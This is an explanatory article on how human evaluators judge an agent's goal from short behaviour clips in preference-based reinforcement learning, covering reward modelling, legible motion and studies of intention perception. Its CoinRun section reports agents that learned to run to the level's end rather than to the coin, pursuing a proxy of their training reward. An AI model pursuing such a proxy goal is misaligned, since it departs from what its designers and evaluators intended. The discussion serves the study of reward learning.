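# What Evaluators Can and Cannot Infer About an Agent's Goal from Brief Behaviour Segments

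## Agents, clips and preference labels

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains robots, game-playing programs and other artificial agents from human judgments. A person watches two short video clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A program uses hundreds or thousands of these choices to work out a scoring rule that matches them, and the agent then practises until it scores well. The method suits tasks, such as a backflip, that people can recognise but struggle to define with a formula.

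Preference labelling from clips depends heavily on what a person can gather from a second or two of video. Someone who watches a robot arm swing left across a table can tell whether the swing was smooth. It is harder to tell whether the arm was heading for the cup or the plate behind it, and the viewer's ability to do so may depend on how long the clip is, where it ends and where the camera was.

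### A delivery van on a grid

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the learner and decision-maker, and its environment is everything it acts on. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe their interaction as a loop of discrete steps in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and selects an action. It then receives a new state and a number called the reward.

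Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, built a simulated delivery van so that they could ask people to compare pieces of its driving. The van's state is its cell on the street grid, and an action moves it one cell north, south, east or west. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either event ends the run. Any other move loses 1 point on plain road or 2 on brick, but a coin in the cell adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1 more. Together these scores make up the reward function, a rule that scores each step by how good it is in itself.

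The van's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, for instance "at this junction, go east". A trajectory is one complete run. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, perhaps three consecutive moves, and a clip is the video of that segment. The horizon is the number of steps over which behaviour and its consequences count. The van's horizon extends to the end of the run, which may come long after a clip ends.

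Reward differs from value, which is the total reward to expect from a state onward. In their opening chapter, *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto describe reward as what is good immediately and value as what is good in the long run. Suppose the van is three moves of plain road from the destination and drives straight there. Its next move has a reward of −1, and its position has a value of −1 − 1 + 50 = 48. If it is instead three moves from a sheep and keeps driving at it, the next move still has a reward of −1, but the value is −1 − 1 − 50 = −52. An evaluator who went by reward alone would give a clip of that single move the same score in both cases. To score by value, the evaluator has to forecast later rewards, and Sutton and Barto point out that values are much harder to determine than rewards.

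### The 2017 procedure

Researchers had collected human comparisons of agent behaviour before 2017, some of them comparisons of whole trajectories. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, switched to short clips and combined them with deep neural networks, and much later work starts from their recipe. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward. At the very start the policy is random.
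2. Software cuts pairs of segments out of the resulting trajectories and plays them to an evaluator. Each clip lasts between 1 and 2 seconds, a compromise between what a clip tells and how long it takes to judge.
3. A neural network, the reward predictor, adjusts its predictions to fit the labels collected so far. The agent then trains on the new predictions.

The preference label is the evaluator's answer, which can be the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards "can't tell" answers.

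Most of the evaluators were contractors working from written instructions. They had to pick the clip in which "better things happen", judge only events they had witnessed, and disregard how the agent had got into its situation. The instructions also defined "better". For a simulated robot called Hopper, movement to the right came first and height broke ties. Contractors who labelled Atari games had to play the game themselves for five minutes beforehand, because it is often hard to tell from a short clip what a game is about.

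To get from labels to rewards, the program needs a rule that connects the two. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns paired comparisons into scores, much as chess ratings do. Let R₁ be the sum of predicted rewards over the first clip and R₂ the sum over the second. Then

P(evaluator prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

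If the sums are 3 and 2, the chance that the evaluator prefers the first clip is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Equal sums give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The chance depends only on the difference, so sums of 103 and 102 also give 73%.

Fitting the reward function means finding predicted rewards that make the actual labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the 3-against-2 case, the penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so surprising labels change the predictions more. The team also allowed for a 10% chance that an evaluator answers at random, which lowers the 73% to about 71%. The method assumes that evaluators choose as if they added up the reward in each clip, which Knox and colleagues dispute.

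Contractors took an average of 3 to 5 seconds to label each comparison, and the experiments with human evaluators needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. The evidence for this is somewhat limited, because each human-label curve comes from a single training run and a member of the research team did the labelling for two of the eight tasks. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human labels, the agents learned substantially on most of the seven games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning.

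Human preference labels taught Hopper to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. On a task with a robot called Ant, human labels worked better than labels that a program had computed from the true reward. This was apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an upright robot, a standard that the true reward captured less well.

Continuing to collect labels during training also matters. When the team gathered all the labels at the beginning, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence.

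Segment comparisons are still in regular use. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, describes them as a way to rank finished policies and to train reward models. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training a real robot arm took only 5 human labels for lifting a banana and 10 for opening a drawer. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) used segment preferences to fine-tune language models. The evaluator is often no longer a person. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that process both images and text now supply pairwise labels in bulk, but pass on their own errors.

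### Three questions in one label

An evaluator asked which clip is better may answer based on how well the agent did in the clip, what the agent seems to be trying to do, or how closely either of these matches what the evaluator wants.

The textbook vocabulary makes it easy to confuse the agent's goal with the evaluator's. In Sutton and Barto's framework, the agent's goal is to maximise reward, and the designer uses reward to communicate what they want, so the agent by definition has the goal it was given. But a trained agent can pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training, so it helps to reserve "the agent's goal" for the outcome its behaviour is actually directed at, whether or not anyone intended it.

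In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In one two-second clip, the agent runs right, jumps over an enemy and touches the coin at the far end. The agent did well, because the evaluator wanted it to get the coin. The obvious interpretation is that the agent was trying to get the coin too.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents were trained on levels where the coin always lay at the end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end, so "move right" described their goal better than "move to the coin". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this case to explain how training can go wrong. An evaluator who saw only the training levels and inferred that the agents' goal was the coin would probably have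 been wrong. Watching more carefully would not have helped, because both goals produce the same video on those levels. Distinguishing the goals required a level where the coin and the end were in different places. The experiment used ordinary rewards rather than preference labels, but the clip would look the same either way.

The agents missed the displaced coin less often than an agent that ignored coins completely would have, so the coin probably had some influence on them. This makes the case slightly less clear-cut than it is usually presented. An agent's goal need not be a single, well-defined thing that a short phrase can capture.

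Brown and Young (2026) studied this more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, some on one object and others on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, over 276 pairings with 100 runs each. A ranking of objects based on some of the pairings predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour. Agents trained on two objects also kept some attraction to features of the first, even when those features played no part in the second stage of training. Clips from that second stage would show an agent going to the right object, with no sign of the older attraction.

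The three answers can also differ in other ways. Suppose a different CoinRun agent is pursuing the coin, and the clip shows it jumping towards the coin and landing on an enemy. Its goal suits the evaluator, but its performance is poor. An evaluator who rewards the attempt might prefer this clip to one of an agent standing still, while one who penalises the collision might prefer the agent standing still. Christiano and colleagues' instructions make the second judgment more likely, because they direct evaluators to events in the clip and supply the standard for judging them, with no question about what the agent was trying to do.

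The learning algorithm receives the two segments and the evaluator's label, but not the evaluator's reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, say that a binary choice carries at most one bit of information. They give the example of a person who wants a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys. Every comparison happens to show a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always picks the large red box. A reward function that favours red fits those labels perfectly, but it will later favour a small red box over a large blue one.

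An overall preference between two clips can combine several criteria. In the standard procedure, an evaluator who picks a clip because the arm seemed to be heading for the cup gives the same label as one who liked how smoothly it moved. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, note that the choice is ambiguous when one robot is faster and the other is safer. They argue that using segments makes the ambiguity worse because the two clips may come from different stages of the task. Their evaluators compared full trajectories and gave a separate answer for each quality they named, such as speed or carefulness.

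## Legible and predictable motion: inferring a goal from part of a path

When a person and a robot arm clear a table together, the person has to work out which object the arm is reaching for so they can pick up a different one. Roboticists have studied how early in a movement people can do this and how a robot could make it easier. Their mathematics also applies to clips, which show only part of a path.

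Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that legibility and predictability are different properties of motion and can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer would expect given the goal. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion. Earlier work often assumed that a robot's intentions would be clear as long as it moved in an expected way.

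Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference between predictable and legible motion to handwriting. People write their diaries in their usual hand, as their friends would expect, but write more carefully when someone else has to read a note. Similarly, if there is only one object on a table, a straight reach is both expected and clear. If there are two close together, people still expect a straight reach for the one on the right, but for much of the way the arm could be going for either. An arm that first swings out to the right makes its target clear sooner, but fewer people would expect that path.

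### From a path to a probability

Measuring either property requires a model of what observers expect. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect an agent to reach its goal efficiently, which psychologists call the principle of rational action. A cost function C measures inefficiency. If C is path length, for instance, the most predictable path is a straight line. The model makes a path's probability proportional to exp(−C), so a path whose C is one unit higher than another's is 37% as likely.

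Bayes' rule turns this into an inference about goals. After the observer has seen part of a path, the probability of a goal is proportional to its prior, meaning how likely it seemed beforehand, multiplied by the chance that an agent with that goal would have started out this way. To find that chance, take all the paths from the start to the goal, weight each by exp(−C), and work out what share of the total weight belongs to paths that begin with the observed part. There are infinitely many such paths, so Dragan and Srinivasa use an approximation based on the cheapest one. The result is

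P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − D_G(Q)) / exp(−D_G(S))

Here S is the start, Q is the point the agent has reached, C(S→Q) is the cost of the path between them, and D_G(x) is the cost of the lowest-cost path from x to goal G. The numerator reflects the lowest-cost trip to G that includes the observed movement, and the denominator reflects the lowest-cost trip from the start to G. A goal therefore loses probability to the extent that the observed movement was a detour on the way to it.

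The legibility score of a whole path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G*, as the path unfolds, with more weight on early moments:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be the time remaining, which gives the first half of the movement three quarters of the total weight. If an observer assigns the actual goal a probability of 50% throughout the first half and 100% throughout the second, the score is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.625.

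### A worked example with two goals

Suppose there are two candidate goals, A and B, and they seem equally likely at first. The cost of the observed path is the same whichever goal the agent has, so it cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities. Taking logarithms leaves

ln(P(B) / P(A)) = [D_B(S) − D_B(Q)] − [D_A(S) − D_A(Q)]

Each bracket is the agent's progress toward one goal, so the log-odds of B equal the agent's progress toward B minus its progress toward A. For a clip, S is the agent's position in the first frame and Q is its position in the last.

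Suppose A is at (−3, 4), B is at (3, 4), and the cost is distance travelled. The agent goes from (0, 0) up to (0, 2), then heads straight for B.

| Clip | Progress toward B | Progress toward A | Log-odds of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0, 2) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 50% |
| (0, 2) to (1.5, 3) | 1.80 | −1.00 | 2.81 | 94% |
| (1.5, 3) to (3, 4) | 1.80 | −1.39 | 3.19 | 96% |
| Whole run | 5.00 | −1.00 | 6.00 | 99.8% |

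The first clip brings the agent equally close to both goals, so it gives no reason to favour either, even though the agent ends up at B. The second clip covers slightly less distance but gives B a probability of 94%.

The percentages depend on the scale. If the same layout were half the size, the probability of B after the second clip would be only 80%. Multiplying all the costs by a constant has the same effect, and the constant can represent how reliably the agent takes efficient routes. If the constant is close to zero, the agent moves almost at random, as many agents do early in training, and its movements reveal very little about its goal.

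The log-odds from consecutive clips add up to the log-odds for the whole run. In this example the total is 6 for any route from (0, 0) to B, because only the endpoints matter. A more legible route therefore shifts evidence from the later clips to the early ones. If the agent swings wide to (4, 2) before turning back to B, the first leg gives B a probability of 99%. But a clip of the return from (4, 2) to (3.5, 3) gives B only 60%, because the agent is moving left and getting closer to both goals.

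A real viewer of that last clip would probably be more confident, because the agent is already so close to B. The formula leaves this out, since it takes the position in the first frame as given and counts only the movement that follows. The model in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each position by how near it is to each goal and ignores the direction of travel. People presumably use both kinds of evidence.

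### Experiments with observers

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot named HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects close together. Each character had a predictable path and a legible path that swung out to the right. The researchers slowed the videos down and cropped out the human's head so that the person's gaze would not reveal the target.

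Some participants learned the goal in advance, drew the path they expected, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. On average, they rated the predictable paths 0.8 points higher than the legible ones. Other participants did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. They scored zero if they were wrong, and if they were right, they scored more the earlier they answered. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences were statistically significant but small, with the type of path accounting for about 2% of the variation in each case.

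HERB did not fit the pattern. People found its legible path at least as predictable as its straight one. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, they got five different answers. One person thought that HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. (The results for the human are also unclear. The paper counts its straight path as more predictable, but prints a p-value of 0.28, possibly by mistake.)

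A serious difficulty for the model is that it requires knowing what the observer considers efficient. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, call it restrictive to assume that the observer and the robot share a cost function. They propose estimating people's expectations from the movements they demonstrate and the corrections they give the robot. Evaluators who label clips of an unfamiliar robot may well expect different things of it, and so draw different conclusions from the same clip.

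Exaggeration also has limits. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa wrote a program that starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the legibility score. With two goals, the program could keep adjusting the path forever, because moving it further from the wrong goal always raised the score slightly. They therefore capped the path's cost and made seven videos of a dot with different caps, from the lowest possible cost up to 320. They analysed responses from 297 people, each of whom watched one video and stopped it when they felt confident about the goal.

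Legibility rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off. The researchers had expected it to fall at higher caps, but it did not fall significantly even at 320. However, they noticed that people who saw the most exaggerated path tended to guess either immediately or at the very end, which suggested that the middle was confusing. They ran a second study in which 90 people watched exactly the first half of a path, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. People were more accurate and more confident at a cap of 40 than with the straight path or at 320. Those who saw the path at 320 were also more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.45 for the drop in confidence between 40 and 320, but this looks like another misprint. The test statistic, t(57) = 2.43, corresponds to about 0.02.)

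The second study is closer to preference labelling, because evaluators do not choose when a clip ends. It also shows that a person who sees a strange detour can conclude that the agent wants something other than A or B. The two-goal formula does not capture this, because the detour counts equally against both goals and cancels out.

Legible motion also helps people working alongside a robot. Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* reports a study of physical collaboration in which legible motion worked better than predictable motion. Predictable motion worked better, by a larger margin, than motion planned only to reach the goal without collisions.

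### Consequences for preference labels

An evaluator's preference between two clips can depend on whether they know the agent's goal. In the earlier example, two agents might both be going from (0, 0) to B. After one unit of travel, the first has gone straight towards B and is at (0.6, 0.8), while the second has gone sideways to (1, 0). The probability that B is the goal is 69% given the straight clip and 77% given the sideways clip. But the first agent has moved 1 unit closer to B, and the second only 0.53 units. An evaluator who knows that B is the goal and cares about progress should prefer the straight clip, while one who doesn't know the goal and likes an agent to look purposeful may prefer the sideways clip.

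An efficient agent can look undecided for a long time if the goals are close together. With goals at (−1, 4) and (1, 4), an observer is only 61% confident in the right-hand goal when the agent has gone halfway to it in a straight line. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) reproduced this situation with a real robot arm by placing two objects so that the arm would set off in nearly the same direction for either. Obstacles can make the problem worse. If a wall runs across the example with a single gap at (0, 2), the best routes to A and B are identical as far as the gap, so a perfectly efficient agent gives an observer no clue to its goal until it has passed through.

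If evaluators mark down clips that look aimless, the reward function may penalise the part of an efficient route that several goals share. If they favour clips in which the goal is obvious, it may reward exaggeration, and the agent will learn to take longer paths than it needs. These are predictions from the model. The experiments measured how well people guessed goals and how closely paths matched their expectations, but not which clips people preferred.

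Evaluators' prior beliefs also matter. Someone who has read the task instructions knows what the agent is supposed to do, and may assume that it is trying to do it. Suppose an evaluator starts out 90% sure that the agent wants B. After the uninformative first clip they are still 90% sure, but might feel that the clip confirmed their view. If they instead see the agent go from (0, 2) halfway to A, the formula still gives B a 35% probability.

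### Goals that are not on the list

The formula's answer depends on which goals are listed, because it divides all the probability among them. In the worked example, the clip from (0, 0) to (0, 2) gave A and B 50% each. With a third possible goal straight ahead at (0, 6), the same clip gives that goal 48% and A and B 26% each. If the third goal is the real one but the observer has not thought of it, the formula gives it zero probability, however long the clip lasts.

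Legible motion is also harder to produce when there are more possible goals. Dragan and Srinivasa found that with three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because curving to either side would suggest one of the other goals.

A robot's goal can be to pass someone on a particular side rather than to reach a place. A person walking towards a robot in a corridor may care more about the passing side than about the robot's destination. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) treats signalling the destination and signalling the passing side as separate kinds of legibility, and hypothesises that people infer a robot's intent faster and more accurately when its motion signals the passing side.

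Other goals are on the list but cannot be told apart, such as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level in CoinRun's training levels. The log-odds between these two stay at zero for every clip, even one of the entire run. A longer clip helps only if it includes a point where the candidate goals require different movements.

### Goals and mistakes

The formula also assumes that the agent is nearly rational, so moving away from a goal lowers the probability that the agent wants it. If an agent reliably did the opposite of what would serve its goal, all the costs in the formula would need a minus sign, and the clip that gave B 94% would give A 94%. Such an agent would be very odd, but nothing in the clip rules it out.

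In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) develop this into a general argument. They write about machines that try to learn what humans want by observing them, but the logic applies to other agents too. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and errors. An observer has to infer both parts from what the agent does.

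Their first result is that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that connects the two, such as one that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. This holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible state, so more or longer clips cannot solve the problem. The result also applies to the CoinRun test, where moving the coin separated the two goals only on the assumption that the agents were competent. An agent that wanted the coin but could not recognise it in an unfamiliar place might have run past it in the same way.

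A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and argue that the simplest explanations are useless:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner just outputs the policy.
- The agent receives a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
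- The agent receives −1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations is barely longer than the policy itself. A sensible explanation, in which the agent wants certain things and makes certain mistakes, also has to specify which of its actions are mistakes. Every sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same length, in which the agent wants the reverse and plans against its own wants. Choosing the wrong explanation could lead to very high regret, because for any policy the observer adopts to serve the agent's wishes, there is a reward function under which that policy's regret is at least half the largest possible.

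The first result is hard to dispute, but the argument about simplicity is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann describe its main claims as semi-formal. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

A stronger objection is that a sensible explanation may be complex without being more complex than the policy. If the agent really does have a goal and plan for it, the shortest description of its behaviour might be a description of the goal and the planner, which would already contain the sensible explanation. A possible defence is that the explanation also classifies each action as a mistake or not, and a program that produces both the policy and these classifications should be longer than one that produces the policy alone. This works only if there is no easy way to derive the classifications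 from the policy. There is no obvious way to do so, but that does not prove that none exists.

One could also object that the argument from opposites proves too much, since two reversals that cancel out could be added to any scientific theory, and simplicity is still a good guide in science. But if two theories in physics always make the same predictions, it rarely matters which one people use, whereas two explanations of an agent can make the same predictions and still imply opposite actions for someone who wants to give the agent what it wants.

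In practice, evaluators can infer more than the argument may suggest, because they bring their own assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that do not come from behaviour alone. Psychological experiments with brief movements show how much people can infer with such assumptions. An agent's trainers also know how it learns and can test its skills separately. But any judgment about an agent's goal still depends on a judgment about how competent it is. A robot arm that turns away from the cup may be reaching skilfully for the plate or clumsily for the cup.

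### When people step in to correct a robot

Recent experiments on corrections suggest that people's beliefs about a robot's competence affect how they respond to its movements, perhaps more than legibility does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab and redirect the arm at any time. The competent version was on course to succeed in 75% of attempts, and the incompetent version in 25%. The arm's motion was predictable, legible or deliberately illegible, in which case the arm first moved towards holes it was not going to use.

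People corrected the competent robot sooner than the incompetent one when the motion was legible (after an average of 13.6 seconds, compared with 14.8) or predictable (13.5 seconds, compared with 14.3). The study reports no such difference for illegible motion. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later. People also made unnecessary corrections in 10% of the competent robot's good attempts, compared with 2% for the incompetent robot. They missed 3% of the competent robot's failures and 11% of the incompetent robot's. The researchers suggest that people held the competent robot to a higher standard and gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

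Legibility by itself had no clear effect on when people stepped in or how well they judged whether the robot would fail. Each group had only ten people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The timing analysis also treated all attempts as independent, even though each person contributed many, which may make the timing differences look more certain than they are.

Legibility did somewhat affect the quality of the corrections. People who used more force generally moved the shape to a more accurate position, but the relationship was weak. With the incompetent robot, it was even weaker when the motion was legible than when it was predictable. A learning algorithm that treats effort as a sign of precision would therefore be less reliable with a legible but error-prone robot.

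Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people on the same kind of task. They trained a model to predict whether and when a person would step in, based on seven features of the robot's motion, including a legibility score. They then removed one feature at a time to measure how much the predictions worsened. No single feature was crucial. Path efficiency was the most consistently useful for predicting later corrections, and how directly the arm was heading for the right hole also helped, but legibility did not stand out. People seem to react to a combination of cues, many of them about whether the robot is moving as it should.

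The same study found that the timing of a correction helps to reveal where the person wants the shape to go, which is the evaluator's goal and may differ from the robot's. When a person first takes hold of the arm, their grip position and push direction give some indication of the intended hole. Adding when they stepped in made the estimate more accurate, except when the analysis included corrections from the last tenth of the movement. Once the person had let go, timing added nothing, because the arm was already very close to the right place.

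Corrections can also supply preference labels without anyone comparing clips. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, derive two kinds of label from each correction. One ranks the person's corrected movement above the robot's planned movement. The other ranks each moment before the correction above the next, on the assumption that the person saw the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse. The first kind was particularly good for inferring where the person wanted the shape to go. The second was better for predicting when they would step in, with an average error of about one second. A version that assumed the behaviour first improved and then got worse predicted the timing less well.

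That study used only corrections from the first 90% of the robot's planned movement, which left 876, or about a quarter of the total. Most people waited until the robot had almost finished, partly because half of the planned failures were near misses that would have been difficult to spot earlier. Even so, people typically watched for more than 13 seconds before they decided the robot was going wrong, while the clips in Christiano and colleagues' procedure last 1 or 2 seconds.

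## What people read from brief movements

People readily see goals in movement, even when cardboard shapes are moving. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the women only to write down what happened. One viewer described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, usually people but in two cases birds.

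The researchers told another 36 viewers to treat the shapes as people. Thirty-five described the large triangle with words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and 33 thought the disc had gone into the house because it was frightened or wanted protection. They agreed less about why the triangles were fighting. Half said two men were fighting over a woman, 11 said the large triangle was just a bully, and one saw an angry mother whose children had come home late. Another 44 people watched the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner and the disc had come to kill him.

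Heider and Simmel's experiment shows how readily people attribute goals to moving shapes. It does not show how accurately people infer goals, because the shapes had none and Heider and Simmel were not trying to measure correctness. The experiment also suggests some caution about agreement between evaluators, since 35 out of 36 people who see the same intention in a clip may only share a way of interpreting movement.

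### Judging a goal partway along a path

To study how people infer an agent's goal from its movements, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The dots represented aliens, each heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused before the dot arrived, and people rated how likely each goal was. The dot left a trail so that people didn't have to remember its path.

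People were usually unsure at first and became more confident as the dot kept moving. They also considered what the dot could have done instead. In some mazes, a wall in the dot's way had a gap that offered a short cut to B. If the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest moves fitted both goals equally well. If it then turned towards B, they quickly changed their minds.

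The researchers compared these ratings with four models. Like the formula for legible motion, the models use Bayes' rule and assume that agents tend to move efficiently. The models differ in which goals the agent can have.

Two more experiments used the same kind of maze. In one, 16 people saw a longer path and then judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the other, 23 people watched up to four complete runs and predicted the alien's route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

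| What the model assumes | Judging during the run | Judging afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps one goal until it gets there | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The agent can change its goal after any move | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The agent may go through one other place on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is probably whatever the agent last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

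The model matched people's judgments best in the first two experiments when it allowed the agent's goal to change. The best-fitting version gave the agent a 25% chance of changing its goal after each move. At that rate, an agent keeps the same goal for eight moves only 10% of the time, so older moves are weaker evidence of its current goal than recent ones.

The simple rule of using the last move did almost as well, because in most of the animations the last move was about as informative as the whole path. The rule failed when the dot had ignored the gap, because the useful evidence came early. A clip that started after the dot had rounded the wall would have left that evidence out.

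In the route-prediction experiment, people expected the alien to make a detour if they had seen it go out of its way to the same place in several runs. Large detours that no obstacle could explain were the most persuasive. Someone who sees one short clip of each agent has much less evidence.

These correlations measure how closely people's ratings match a model's probabilities, not how often people were right. The results suggest that people reason sensibly if the agent is fairly efficient and its goal is one of those marked on the screen.

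### Chasing, guarding and playing

In *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005) had pairs of people in separate rooms each steer an arrowhead around a shared screen. The researchers told them which of six interactions to act out (chasing, fighting, courting, following, guarding or playing), so each recording had a correct answer. Twelve German adults watched 40-second recordings and chose among the six. They were right 75% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. In a later experiment, Shuar adults from the Ecuadorian Amazon did as well as German adults.

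People recognised chasing most often, at 88%, and guarding least often, at 63%. They mistook guarding for playing in a quarter of trials. This may be because a chaser has to respond every time its target turns, whereas a guard has little to do until someone tries to get past.

These figures probably overstate how well people would do with ordinary movement. The pairs earned money whenever a third person guessed their interaction correctly, so they had a reason to exaggerate. The researchers also kept only the four clearest of 40 recordings of each interaction. Accuracy was 49% in an earlier study, where the researchers told people how to move and did not pay them for being understood. An agent in training usually has no incentive to make its intentions clear.

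Short displays can be enough for this kind of judgment. McAleer (2006), in *Understanding Intentions in Animacy Displays Derived from Human Motion*, turned videos of people into moving shapes and tested nearly the same six interactions, replacing courting with flirting. Observers identified the interactions accurately from displays of 1, 5 and 10 seconds, and did as well after 5 seconds as after about 30.

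Experiments in *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* found that a chase does not stand out automatically among other moving objects, so viewers have to be looking in the right place to notice it. Each extra object slowed the search for a chase twice as much as it slowed the search for objects of matching colour. An evaluator could easily miss a chase in a crowded clip.

### Guessing what a grasp is for

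Someone who reaches for a bottle may be about to drink or pour. The hand goes to the same place either way, so any clue has to come from how it moves. *The visible face of intention*, a 2014 review, describes an experiment in which people picked up a disk either to throw it or to fit it carefully into place. They spent longer slowing down during the reach when they were going to fit it. But an object's weight and fragility also affect how people reach for it, so a slow approach could mean that the person plans to place the object carefully or that the object is fragile.

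Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, filmed 17 people reaching for a bottle to drink or to pour. Motion-capture cameras tracked 16 features of each movement, such as the height of the wrist. From these measurements, a statistical classifier identified the intention correctly 92.3% of the time, so the movements contained information about the intention.

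Human observers used little of the information in the movements. They watched videos that stopped when the fingers touched the bottle. Eighteen people saw the 100 most typical movements and rated how confident they were in each answer. Their ratings would correctly order a randomly chosen pair of one drinking and one pouring movement about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seventeen others saw a wider set of 256 movements and got 51.9% right, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

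Cavallo and colleagues then worked out which features observers relied on. For example, people tended to answer "pour" if the wrist was low about 70% of the way through the reach. The researchers built a model of these habits and used it to pick 100 new movements that people should find easy. A new group of 17 people got 67.7% of them right. In a follow-up, *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* (2018), observers were right about 74% of the time, again close to what such a model predicted.

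The gap between the information in a movement and the information people use is easier to compare in bits. If drinking and pouring are equally common, and so are both kinds of mistake, then a guess that is right with probability p provides

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about the intention. The classifier's 92.3% is worth 0.61 bits per movement, the observers' 67.7% is worth 0.09, and 51.9% is worth about 0.001. The comparison is slightly unfair to the observers, because the classifier had precise measurements and had learned from labelled examples. Still, an algorithm that learns from preference labels receives only what evaluators notice and act on. A clue that is plain in the recorded data may never reach it.

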